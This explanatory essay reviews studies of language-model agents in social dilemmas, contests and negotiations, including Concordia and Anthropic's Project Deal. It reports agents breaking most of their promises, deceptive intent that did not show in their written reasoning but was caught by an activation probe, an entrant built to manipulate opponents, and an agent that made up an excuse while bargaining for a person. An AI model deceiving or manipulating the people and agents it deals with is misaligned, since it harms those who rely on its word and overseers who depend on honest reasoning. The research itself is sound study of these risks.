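A broken promise is harder to judge if the speaker might have made a mistake. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had copies of Gemma 3 12B play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 30 rounds. The software reversed each move with 10% probability, the same noise level as in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment.

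Neutral agents had no special character. Benevolent agents cared as much about their partner's payoff as their own and did not want to deceive anyone. Deceptive agents put their own payoff first and could consider misleading their partner. After signalling that they would cooperate, neutral agents failed to do so 1% of the time, benevolent agents 0% of the time, and deceptive agents 84% of the time.

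After both players had defected, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation from 9% to 22%. Repeated conversation had helped Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs recover in much the same way. But honesty did not guarantee cooperation, and even with messages, benevolent agents cooperated in only a third of rounds.

Deceptive agents did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma because their partners could stop cooperating with them. They did much better in a four-player game resembling *Clean Up*, in which players harvest apples and clean up pollution. The other players in this game could not punish a free-rider without letting the pollution hurt everyone. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.8 apples per round without messages and 7.1 with them, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.1 to 1.4. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43% of the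 rounds in which they harvested.

The deceptive agents' written reasoning did not show which promises they would break. A classifier that read the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) perfectly separated the promises the agents intended to keep from those they intended to break, but they intended to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises in this test. The researchers also read the activations while the agent was stating its move, so the classifier may have detected the coming move rather than an intention to deceive.

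### Whether reasoning makes models less generous

If a model breaks promises because it calculates what it can gain, more reasoning might make it less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning reduced cooperation in several models. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of one-shot Public Goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to work through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

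They then compared models designed to reason before answering with similar models that answer directly. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated this often:

| Company | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% (GPT-4o) | 16% (o1) |
| Google | 96% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 3% (Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 3% (V3) | 0% (R1) |
| Anthropic | 100% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 96% (extended thinking) |

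The effect was very large for OpenAI's and Google's models but small for Anthropic's, and DeepSeek's model barely cooperated to begin with. The step-by-step test may also have pushed GPT-4o towards selfishness. The model wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last was to "ensure self-interest".

In repeated games, groups of four o1 agents earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. Someone choosing an agent to represent them would therefore have a reason to pick o1, even though everyone would earn less if they all picked it.

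Newer tests give less support to a general link between reasoning and selfishness. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between the companies that made the models explained more of this variation than differences in reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its reasoning version 26.5%. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Gemini's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma changed little across four levels of reasoning effort.

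Models that reason also differ greatly from each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined agents' private thoughts in a task where agents lost nothing by helping others. It found reasoning in favor of defection in 39.3% of the thoughts from OpenAI's o3, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

Reasoning sometimes helps. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 cooperated every time in the Harmony game, which models without reasoning had misunderstood. They also tended to respond more strongly to their counterpart's strategy. Reasoning probably makes a model better at pursuing whatever goal its training and instructions have given it, whether or not that goal includes other people's interests.

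### What this means for people

How often models break promises to each other is a poor guide to how often they will break promises to people. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements to other models in the dinner game, yet it kept nearly all its promises to cooperate in the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, where its counterparts were people. But the experiments also differed in their instructions and in how players could retaliate. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can punish one partner, whereas a diner who retaliates by ordering an expensive dish raises the bill for the whole table.

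A fair judgement would also need a comparison with people, but Shi and colleagues did not test people on their scenarios. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people broke almost half of their agreements with each other.

The follow-up by Shi and colleagues suggests how a trusting person could lose money. When one Llama agent dined with four Claude agents, it tended to order a cheap dish after they announced cheap dishes, but they then ordered expensive ones. It earned an average of $0.02 per round, compared with $2.62 for each Claude agent. Letting it announce last, after hearing the others, did not help. But the outcome depended on the group. Two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.85 more per round than their partners.

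Agents may also stop cooperating when the other player can no longer retaliate. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. An upgrade can also change an agent's behavior. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time, but GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6% of the time. Either change could surprise someone who has learned to rely on an agent.

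In everyday use, an agent may also break a promise without being tempted to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) concerns agents that promise things they cannot do. For example, an assistant that can't start a conversation might promise to check back tomorrow.

### Three explanations for a broken promise

The simplest explanation for the broken promises is that the prompt told models to pursue their own interest, but this can't be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues told every model to "maximize your final payout" and did not ask it to be honest, so a model that protected its payout by breaking a promise was following its instructions. Instructions clearly matter, since a short description of a deceptive character raised Gemma's rate of broken promises from about 1% to 84%. But the neutral agents also had to consider their own long-run interest, and they rarely lied.

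A model may also treat the task as a game in which bluffing is acceptable, as in poker. The prompt described the situation as "a strategic game" and used well-known puzzles from economics. A model that lies about its dinner order there might still keep a promise to a customer.

The most worrying possibility is that the model's earlier promises have little influence on what it does later, whatever its goal or setting. This was true of Cicero's promises. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if it was following the instruction to maximize its payout.

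Changing one feature of the experiment at a time would help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt rewards self-interest | Remove the instruction to maximize the payout, but keep the game and its payoffs | The model keeps many more promises |
| The model treats the task as a game | Keep the instruction and payoffs, but describe an ordinary job in which someone relies on the promise | The model keeps many more promises |
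| The model's commitments are weak | Compare the same choice with and without an earlier promise, in both settings and without the instruction | The promise makes little difference to the choice |

The most important comparison missing from these experiments is between how a model behaves with and without a promise. Suppose a model orders the cheap dish 40% of the time when it has promised nothing and 45% of the time after promising to order it. It breaks 55% of its promises, but the five-point change in its behavior is more informative. If it ordered the cheap dish only 5% of the time without a promise, the breach rate would be the same, but promising would have changed its behavior by 40 points.

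Researchers could also vary how much a model gains by breaking a promise. A model that gives promises some weight should keep one when breaking it would earn an extra dollar, even if it would break it for a hundred. To find out how this affects people, researchers should test promises that the model itself makes to people who could lose real money.

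## The Concordia contest: measuring cooperation with unfamiliar partners

In 2024, Smith and colleagues ran a contest to test whether a single agent could cooperate in several kinds of situation with partners it had never met. An agent that keeps its word in one game may still bargain badly or be an unreliable ally in another. The contest was based on Melting Pot, but its agents could talk. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), the 25 entries averaged 0.426, and only five clearly beat a ready-made baseline.

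### A world made of text

The contest ran on Concordia, a software library developed mainly at Google DeepMind. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, borrowed its design from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In those games, one person, the game master, describes the world, and the players say what they want to do. In Concordia, a language model is the game master. Agents write their intended actions in ordinary language, and the game master decides what happens and tells each agent what it can observe.

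Some facts have to be exact. In an economic simulation, for example, the game master tracks each agent's money and can stop agents from spending more than they have. Designers can write ordinary code for such rules and let the model generate the rest.

Each agent has a memory containing its character's life history and everything it has observed. All of this would not fit into a prompt, so the agent's software retrieves the parts that seem relevant. A typical agent then answers three questions: what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person would do in that situation.

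In the contest's haggling scenario, merchants bargain over fruit in a place called Fruitville. In one game, Maeve is trying to sell bruised apples to Linnea. One turn goes roughly like this:

1. The game master tells Maeve's agent that Linnea has offered one coin per apple.
2. The agent's software gathers Maeve's memories and goals into a prompt.
3. The language model writes a reply, in which Maeve calls the offer a bit low and suggests one and a quarter.
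4. The game master adds the reply to the record and passes it to Linnea, who can accept or continue bargaining.

When the bargaining ends, a scoring model turns the outcome into points.

Maeve had earlier said that she paid two coins for each apple. If that was true, she was now offering to sell each one at a loss of three-quarters of a coin. This could be sensible, since she had already spent the money and bruised apples don't keep. If the claim was false, she had lied to push up the price. The language model that summarised her behavior for the researchers praised her "cooperative intent" without considering either possibility.

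### Residents and visitors

Smith and colleagues describe cooperative intelligence as finding mutual gains across many environments and partners. They adapt a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

As in Melting Pot, each test puts the agent among "background" players. Tests run in one of two modes. In **resident** mode, copies of the tested agent form the majority. In **visitor** mode, the tested agent joins a majority of background players.

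Suppose five workers are deciding whether to strike, and the boss will raise wages if at least four of them do. A resident test might combine four copies of the agent with one worker who never strikes. The copies have to stay on strike while the fifth worker keeps earning. A visitor test might place one copy among four workers who strike only when a labor organizer calls for it. The copy has to notice this custom and follow it. An agent could do well in one test and badly in the other. For instance, it might cooperate well with its own copies but never learn how others do things.

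In the ideal version of the measure, an agent's score depends on the share of all players who make cooperative choices. If four of five workers strike, the share is 0.8. This measure avoids having to compare how much different people value an outcome, but the designers must know in advance which choices are cooperative.

The contest scored agents on their individual returns, which can rise even when the share of cooperators falls. For example, if the other four workers will strike anyway, a visitor who goes to work gets both the raise and the day's wages, but lowers the share of cooperators from 1 to 0.8. Smith and colleagues tried to rule out such cases by building scenarios in which agents could do well only by finding mutual gains. How well the score measures cooperation therefore depends on the scenarios.

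The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, has the same gap. It defines cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but the contest ranked agents by average returns, which measure only how well an agent achieved its own goals.

### The contest

There were five environments. Before the contest, the designers labelled each with the abilities they expected it to require.

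| Environment | Situation | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behavior, following conventions, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, which may unexpectedly be closed | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
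| Haggling | Merchants negotiate the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behavior, calculation |
| State Formation | Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance, and each elder needs support at home | Persuasion, negotiation |

Every entry used the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, so the contest compared ways of using a model rather than the models themselves. Participants wrote only the surrounding software, which controlled what the agent remembered, what it asked the model and how it used the answers. The contest limited how often an agent could call the model, so that a larger budget would not lead to a better result.

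From September to November 2024, teams could try their agents on public scenarios and see their scores. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios they had not seen, with different settings, partners and numbers of players. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts, and that 25 teams entered a final agent.

The average score of 0.426 means that agents got 43% of the way from the lowest possible score in a scenario to the highest, not that they cooperated 43% of the time. The results varied widely, and in one scenario the average was almost 90% of the maximum.

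The organisers ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The top entry was rated 1588 and the baseline, a preset "rational agent", was rated 1477. On the usual Elo scale, a player with that lead would be expected to win about 65% of the time. Fifteen entries ranked above the baseline, but for ten of them the difference could have been due to chance.

The five highest-rated entries and the baseline then played each other. MegaMind, the first-round leader, chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. It came last, behind the baseline. The winner, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, had placed fourth in the first round. It looked for common ground with the other agents while considering its own expected profit. Smith and colleagues also ranked the six finalists using three voting methods, which all gave the same top three in the same order. But changing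 the opponents was enough to move the first-round leader to last place, which is a problem for a measure that is supposed to hold across partners.

Some teams designed their agents around the test. One entry tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and another, Sherlock, switched strategies depending on whether it had found copies of itself. Neither ranked high, finishing 20th and 23rd. But in a resident test, favouring one's own copies can look just like cooperation, even though it doesn't help a person dealing with the agent.

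### Where the agents struggled

Smith and colleagues estimated that agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required them to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behavior.

These estimates can't show that a lack of persuasive skill, for example, caused the low scores. The designers labeled every environment except Haggling, four of the five, as requiring persuasion, so anything else that made Haggling easier would look like an effect of persuasion. Coordination and convention following each appear in only one environment, so their effects are even harder to separate from those of the environment's other features.

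A second analysis estimated each agent's abilities from its pattern of scores. The best agents differed from the rational baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. This analysis is more informative than the first because it compares agents facing the same scenarios, but it relies on the same labels and leaves out agents whose scores the statistical model could not predict well.

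The participants gave a simpler explanation in a survey after the contest. They said their greatest difficulty was the language model's behavior and reasoning, and many had seen an agent say one thing and do another. Smith and colleagues likewise found agents that lost track of their goals, and sometimes the model produced no meaningful output. Gemma 2 9B may have caused much of the poor performance. It was small even in 2024, and current models have long surpassed it.

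Several teams also reported much higher scores in the development phase than in the final evaluation, a sign that they had fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. The unseen scenarios were meant to expose this. The low scores may therefore reflect how the teams prepared, not the most that language models could do. The contest covered only text, without tone of voice, facial expressions or gestures.

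### Newer models with mixed partners

Experiments with newer models suggest that some of the weaknesses have shrunk. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave groups of five agents a shared resource, such as a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Whatever remained after each month's catch doubled, up to 100 tons, so the group could safely take 50 tons a month. Most of the 15 models used up the resource almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for a full year in 53% of runs. Adding a greedy newcomer, much like the intruder in a resident test, reduced this to 33%.

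Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, simulated a similar lake with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round to survive, and some groups could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, every agent survived all 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed everyone, laws hardly helped. The agents often proposed expelling a particular member, but only 1.6% of these proposals passed. The two experiments have different rules, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

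A model's results also depend heavily on its partners. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mixed recent models in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 scored 100% regardless of how many agents used each model, but groups of Gemini and Qwen3-235B averaged 9%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played with Qwen, the score rose from 23% with one Claude agent to 100% with five. Testing Gemini with only one kind of partner could therefore give a misleading picture of how well it cooperates.

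In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which rules help selfish agents cooperate. They told six recent models to pursue their own payoff in four social dilemmas. Without additional rules, all the models consistently defected in single-round games. Repeated play increased cooperation, but much less when an agent's co-players varied.

Contracts and mediators worked best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma tested, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both sign a contract requiring a lone defector to give the cooperator 1.5 of those 3 points. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 2 points rather than 1.5 if the other player cooperates, and 1.5 rather than 1 if the other player defects. A mediator can achieve something similar by choosing for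 both players under a public rule, such as "cooperate if both have delegated to me, and otherwise defect".

The Gemini 3 models did best overall. These agents cooperated because the rules rewarded it, which is a different kind of progress from what the Concordia contest was meant to measure. People who deal with strangers often have no contract to rely on. It is not clear that newer models are better at building trust in such cases, even though they understand the games far better than Gemma 2 9B did.

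### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

No humans took part in the contest. The background players were language models prompted to act like naive altruists, stubborn individuals or people who cooperate only if others do. The designers chose these types "based intuitively on common patterns of human behavior". An agent that did well with these players might also do well with people, but only if the players resemble people in the ways that affect cooperation.

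In 2023, Concordia's creators suggested that models trained on so much human culture could give reasonably realistic answers about what a certain kind of person would do. But they also wrote that there was no consensus on how to interpret simulations of human populations, and that finding out when the results apply to real life should be the field's highest priority. They ranked evidence from real life highest, followed by controlled experiments, observational data and then agreement with earlier theory.

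Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, later distinguished using Concordia to compare AI systems from using it to model real societies. They put the contest in the first category, which mainly requires a fair test with clear scores. The contest can therefore rank agents fairly without resembling human society. But only further testing can show whether agents that score well in it also cooperate well with people.

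Comparisons from 2026 give reasons for doubt. The small models that Gao and Raffo tested generally cooperated more than people and responded differently to a change of partner. The table shows how often people and three of the models cooperated over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
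| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated half as often when their partners changed. Qwen's cooperation rate didn't change, Gemma's barely changed, and Phi's rose. Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner, which is almost exactly how often people cooperated with changing partners, so a match on a single number can be misleading.

The study is weak because the models were small, each played only one series of 100 rounds per condition, and Gao and Raffo did not run significance tests. But the gap between Gemma and people is large, and it would matter in a contest. In this game, a player earns 3 points when both cooperate, 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 when both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. An agent that always cooperates would average 2.64 points per round with partners who cooperate 88% of the time, but only 0.86 with partners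 who cooperate 28.5% of the time, which is less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. A trusting agent that does well among simulated strangers could therefore do poorly among real ones.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 studies that compared models with people in strategic games. Models generally divided money more fairly, cooperated more, or played closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people did. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Most of the studies used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, and Teo took many of the results from abstracts, so the review is better evidence that models and people differ than of how much they differ today.

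Teo's explanation is that models recall the textbook solution to a famous game, while people approximate it with limited time and attention. Teo writes this as

human choice = classical solution + δ

model choice = classical solution

where δ is the systematic human departure from the theory. This fits games in which models play closer to equilibrium than people do. It does not fit the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the classical solution is to defect and GPT-3.5 was further from it than people were. Training to be helpful and agreeable may explain that result better, though the review does not test this.

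The choice of model also matters because, as Affonso found, cooperation rates differ greatly between companies. A researcher who built a simulated village from Anthropic's leading models would see a very different society from one who used OpenAI's newest small ones. If every villager uses the same model, they may also be too alike to show how well agents cope with varied strangers, which the contest was supposed to measure. One market experiment in Teo's review found less variety among models than among people.

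Simulated people can still help find obvious failures cheaply. An agent that forgets its goal or contradicts itself in Fruitville will probably do the same with a human merchant. Prompts and further training can also make models behave more like people. Teo cites a study in which training on responses from past social-science experiments made a model's answers 36% more similar to the distribution of human answers. But the study measured survey and experiment responses, and an agent's partner also has to react to what the agent says over a whole conversation.

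Simulated partners are adequate for a contest if the agents rank in the same order as they would with human partners, even if the simulations don't match people exactly. Researchers could test this by having the highest- and lowest-ranked agents play the same scenarios with people. If the order changed, it would be hard to justify using the ranking to choose an agent that deals with people.

### What rewarding persuasion measures

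Persuasion distinguished the best agents from the baseline, but this doesn't show that they were the best partners. The designers described persuasion as convincing others through reasoned dialogue while keeping a cooperative intent. But the analysis estimated an agent's persuasiveness from its scores in scenarios labelled as needing persuasion. It did not measure whether the agent had changed anyone's mind, or whether it had used true statements to do so.

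Suppose an apple is worth one coin to the seller and two to the buyer. If the seller is reluctant to trade and the buyer persuades them to sell at a fair price, the two are better off by one coin in total. If they have already agreed on a price of 1.5 coins and the buyer talks the seller down to 1.25, the buyer gains a quarter of a coin and the seller loses the same amount. A score based on individual returns rewards the buyer in both cases, even though the second conversation adds nothing to their combined gain.

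Having copies of an agent play both sides helps to distinguish the two cases. The seller, a copy of the same agent, loses the extra quarter-coin that the buyer gains, so hard bargaining does not raise the agent's average. In visitor tests, a background player takes the loss, so hard bargaining can raise the average.

The strike scenario has a similar problem. Persuading fellow workers to strike can benefit everyone if enough of them join, but an agent that urges others to strike and then goes to work itself may earn even more.

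At least one contestant approached the task in this spirit. The description of peace_agent calls its strategy "adversarial" and explains that the agent manipulated opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering their stated plans. The description also calls the contest a zero-sum competition, the opposite of what the organisers intended. The published rankings don't include an agent by that name, so they don't show whether the approach worked.

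However, agents that another language model rated higher for traits such as fairness and empathy tended to earn more. This suggests that success did not usually come from open bullying. But the rater judged the agents by their behavior in the logs, where a skilled manipulator may sound fair and empathetic.

Newer models can also use the same conversation to make peace or argue for war. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), public messages between models reduced conflict. GPT-5 proposed rules, while Gemini mostly appealed to shared gains, though about 9% of Gemini's messages openly argued for dominance or striking first. Counting persuasive messages, or even successful ones, would not distinguish these arguments from the appeals for peace.

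A contest would have to score what happens to the agent's partners to tell good cooperation from effective salesmanship. The organizers could compare the partners' results with those of partners who faced a less persuasive agent, and check the agent's claims against the game master's records. They could also show each partner what the agent knew and ask whether they would still accept the deal. Linnea, for example, could learn what Maeve had really paid for the apples.

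## Project Deal: agents that bargain on people's behalf

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office had copies of its model Claude buy and sell on their behalf for one week. Unlike the apples in Fruitville, the goods were real belongings, and the employees met afterwards to exchange them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, found that people got worse prices when a weaker model represented them, though they don't seem to have noticed.

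Each agent in Project Deal represented a person and dealt with agents representing other people. ChatGPT also acted for people in the economic games run by Dvorak and colleagues, but it made single choices, such as whether to cooperate. The Project Deal agents had to learn what the people they represented wanted, find someone to trade with and agree on a price.

### From an interview to a sale

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes and asked what they wanted to sell and buy, what they would charge or pay, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agent. Everyone had $100 to spend, which they received as a gift card after the experiment, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

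The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or accept one. They bargained in ordinary language, with no set procedure. Once trading began, the employees had no say, and the agents did not consult them or ask them to approve deals.

One employee, Rowan, wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent kept this up while it bought a folding bicycle from a colleague, Celine:

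1. Rowan's agent advertised for a bike of any kind and mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend.
2. Celine's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair, for around $75.
3. Rowan's agent pointed to the tires and the latch, and offered $55.
4. Celine's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65.

A human buyer would probably not have opened by naming $100. All the agents had the same $100 budget, so the figure was not secret, but naming it revealed to Celine's agent that Rowan's might spend the whole budget on a bike.

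In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

Some of the deals show how little information the agents had. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Two others arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog. During the exchange, one of them apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving house. Cicero had similarly made up a girlfriend. A false excuse can do more harm when it comes from a representative, because the other side may take it as a statement about the principal.

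### The secret comparison

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and instructions. In two of the markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The employees did not know about this difference, or which market was real, until they had answered a survey. The real market was one of the two with only Opus, so nobody lost real money through having Haiku.

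Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could compare how the same person or item did with each. Celine's bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented her and for $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders, and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and the buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

Two striking cases could be due to chance, so the averages matter more. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

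| Outcome | With Opus rather than Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an offered item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so each price difference is about an eighth of the average price. In the real market, each agent took part in 5.4 deals on average. At that rate, having Haiku instead of Opus would cost a person roughly $14 over the week, not counting any deals Haiku missed.

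The agents chose whom to trade with, so part of Opus's advantage may come from finding keener partners, as Anthropic acknowledges. The person an agent represents gains whether the agent finds a keener partner or bargains harder, but only finding a keener partner adds to the total benefit. Persuading the same buyer to pay $65 instead of $38 just moves $27 from one colleague to another.

An Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, so buyers and sellers both have a reason to want the stronger model. If both sides have it, the two effects nearly cancel out, leaving a difference of 23 cents.

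The extra deals might be a real gain if Opus agents found trades that Haiku agents would have missed, or Opus agents may simply have reached the best offers first. The totals are no evidence that better agents increased trade overall. The four markets produced 782 deals, an average of about 196, and the real market, with only Opus agents, produced 186.

### What people noticed

The employees gave individual deals a fairness score between 1 and 7. A score near either end meant that one side had come off badly, with a different side at each end. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle. The employees also ranked the sets of items they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents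 might not realise they are losing out.

The survey is weaker evidence for this than the near-identical ratings suggest. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of people in general would prefer the Opus result, a test this small would miss the difference about half the time. A rough calculation from the *p*-value suggests that the satisfaction scores are also compatible with an advantage for Opus of up to 0.7 points.

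Some people may also have noticed that their deals were unfair without this showing in the average fairness rating. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer, a person represented by Haiku who felt cheated in both roles would rate their sales low and their purchases high, and the ratings could still average 4.

On the other hand, the survey made it unusually easy to notice a bad deal, because people saw the results of all four markets. Outside an experiment, Celine would see only that her broken bicycle had sold for $38, with no list price to compare this with, and she might have been glad to be rid of it. So Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but a survey that only 52 people finished cannot establish it.

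The participants were also unusual in that they were volunteers from an AI company, likely to be more comfortable with Claude than most people, and were dealing with colleagues. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Among strangers and businesses, agents would have more reason to mislead each other, and a bad deal could involve a salary or a lease. Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth having, but the random assignment makes the price difference hard to dismiss.

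### Whether it helps to be tough

Some employees told Claude to bargain hard. One, called Brian in the published account, wanted it to start with very low offers. Another employee, Mark, however, wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and "not a haggler".

Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether items sold or to their prices. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had told Claude they wanted about $26 more, and the advantage shrank to about $1 after Anthropic adjusted for this. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

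But employees chose their own instructions, so someone who asked for hard bargaining may have differed from Mark in other ways. Anthropic cites an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompts did affect how their agents performed.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel published in September, tested this in a more controlled way. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then went onto a trading floor to find them a book they would like more. Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with the same people and books but different models and instructions.

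Colliander reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, that 201 employees took part in Project Deal. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and half were told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by six times as much.

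Ruthlessness may have gained so little because there was little to win. Everyone was supposed to go home with one book, so a tough agent could hold out for a better book but could not keep pushing for a better price. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, some of the cooperative agents accepted books lower on their lists so that every agent could bring one back. The group lost very little from this, but the people who got a lower choice were worse off.

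The bigger problem was that the agents did not know the people they represented well. Each employee ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how often the employee's agent would have put a pair of them in the same order. The agents matched 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but the agents still favored the wrong book in nearly two pairs out of five. Anthropic found that this missing information limited the market more than poor trading did.

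### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), mostly at MIT, ran a much larger test of negotiating style. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, they recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for agents in a negotiation competition. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the competition compared instructions, whereas Project Deal mainly compared models.

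Entrants practised on a few cases, including the sale of a used lamp. In the final, each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a lease and a job offer, and either side could walk away. The 2025 paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Colliander gives a later total of over 180,000.

The chair sale involved only the price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a landlord worried about an empty apartment might lower the rent for a tenant who agrees to stay longer. The researchers scored how much value an agent kept for itself, how much the two sides created together, what impression the agent left on its counterpart, and how quickly they agreed.

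They then had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive, competitive and focused on one's own interest. An agent could have both qualities, so the researchers estimated their effects together:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

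β₁ is the change in the outcome associated with one more point of warmth when dominance stays the same, and β₂ is the equivalent for dominance.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | No clear difference |
| Own points when there was a deal (lease and job) | Fewer | More |
| Joint value when there was a deal (lease and job) | No clear difference | Less |
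| Own points including failed talks (lease and job) | More | No clear difference |

Warm agents therefore did well mainly because their talks broke down less often. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* summarizes this as warmer agents achieving better outcomes, which is true overall for the lease and the job offer but leaves out their smaller gains per deal.

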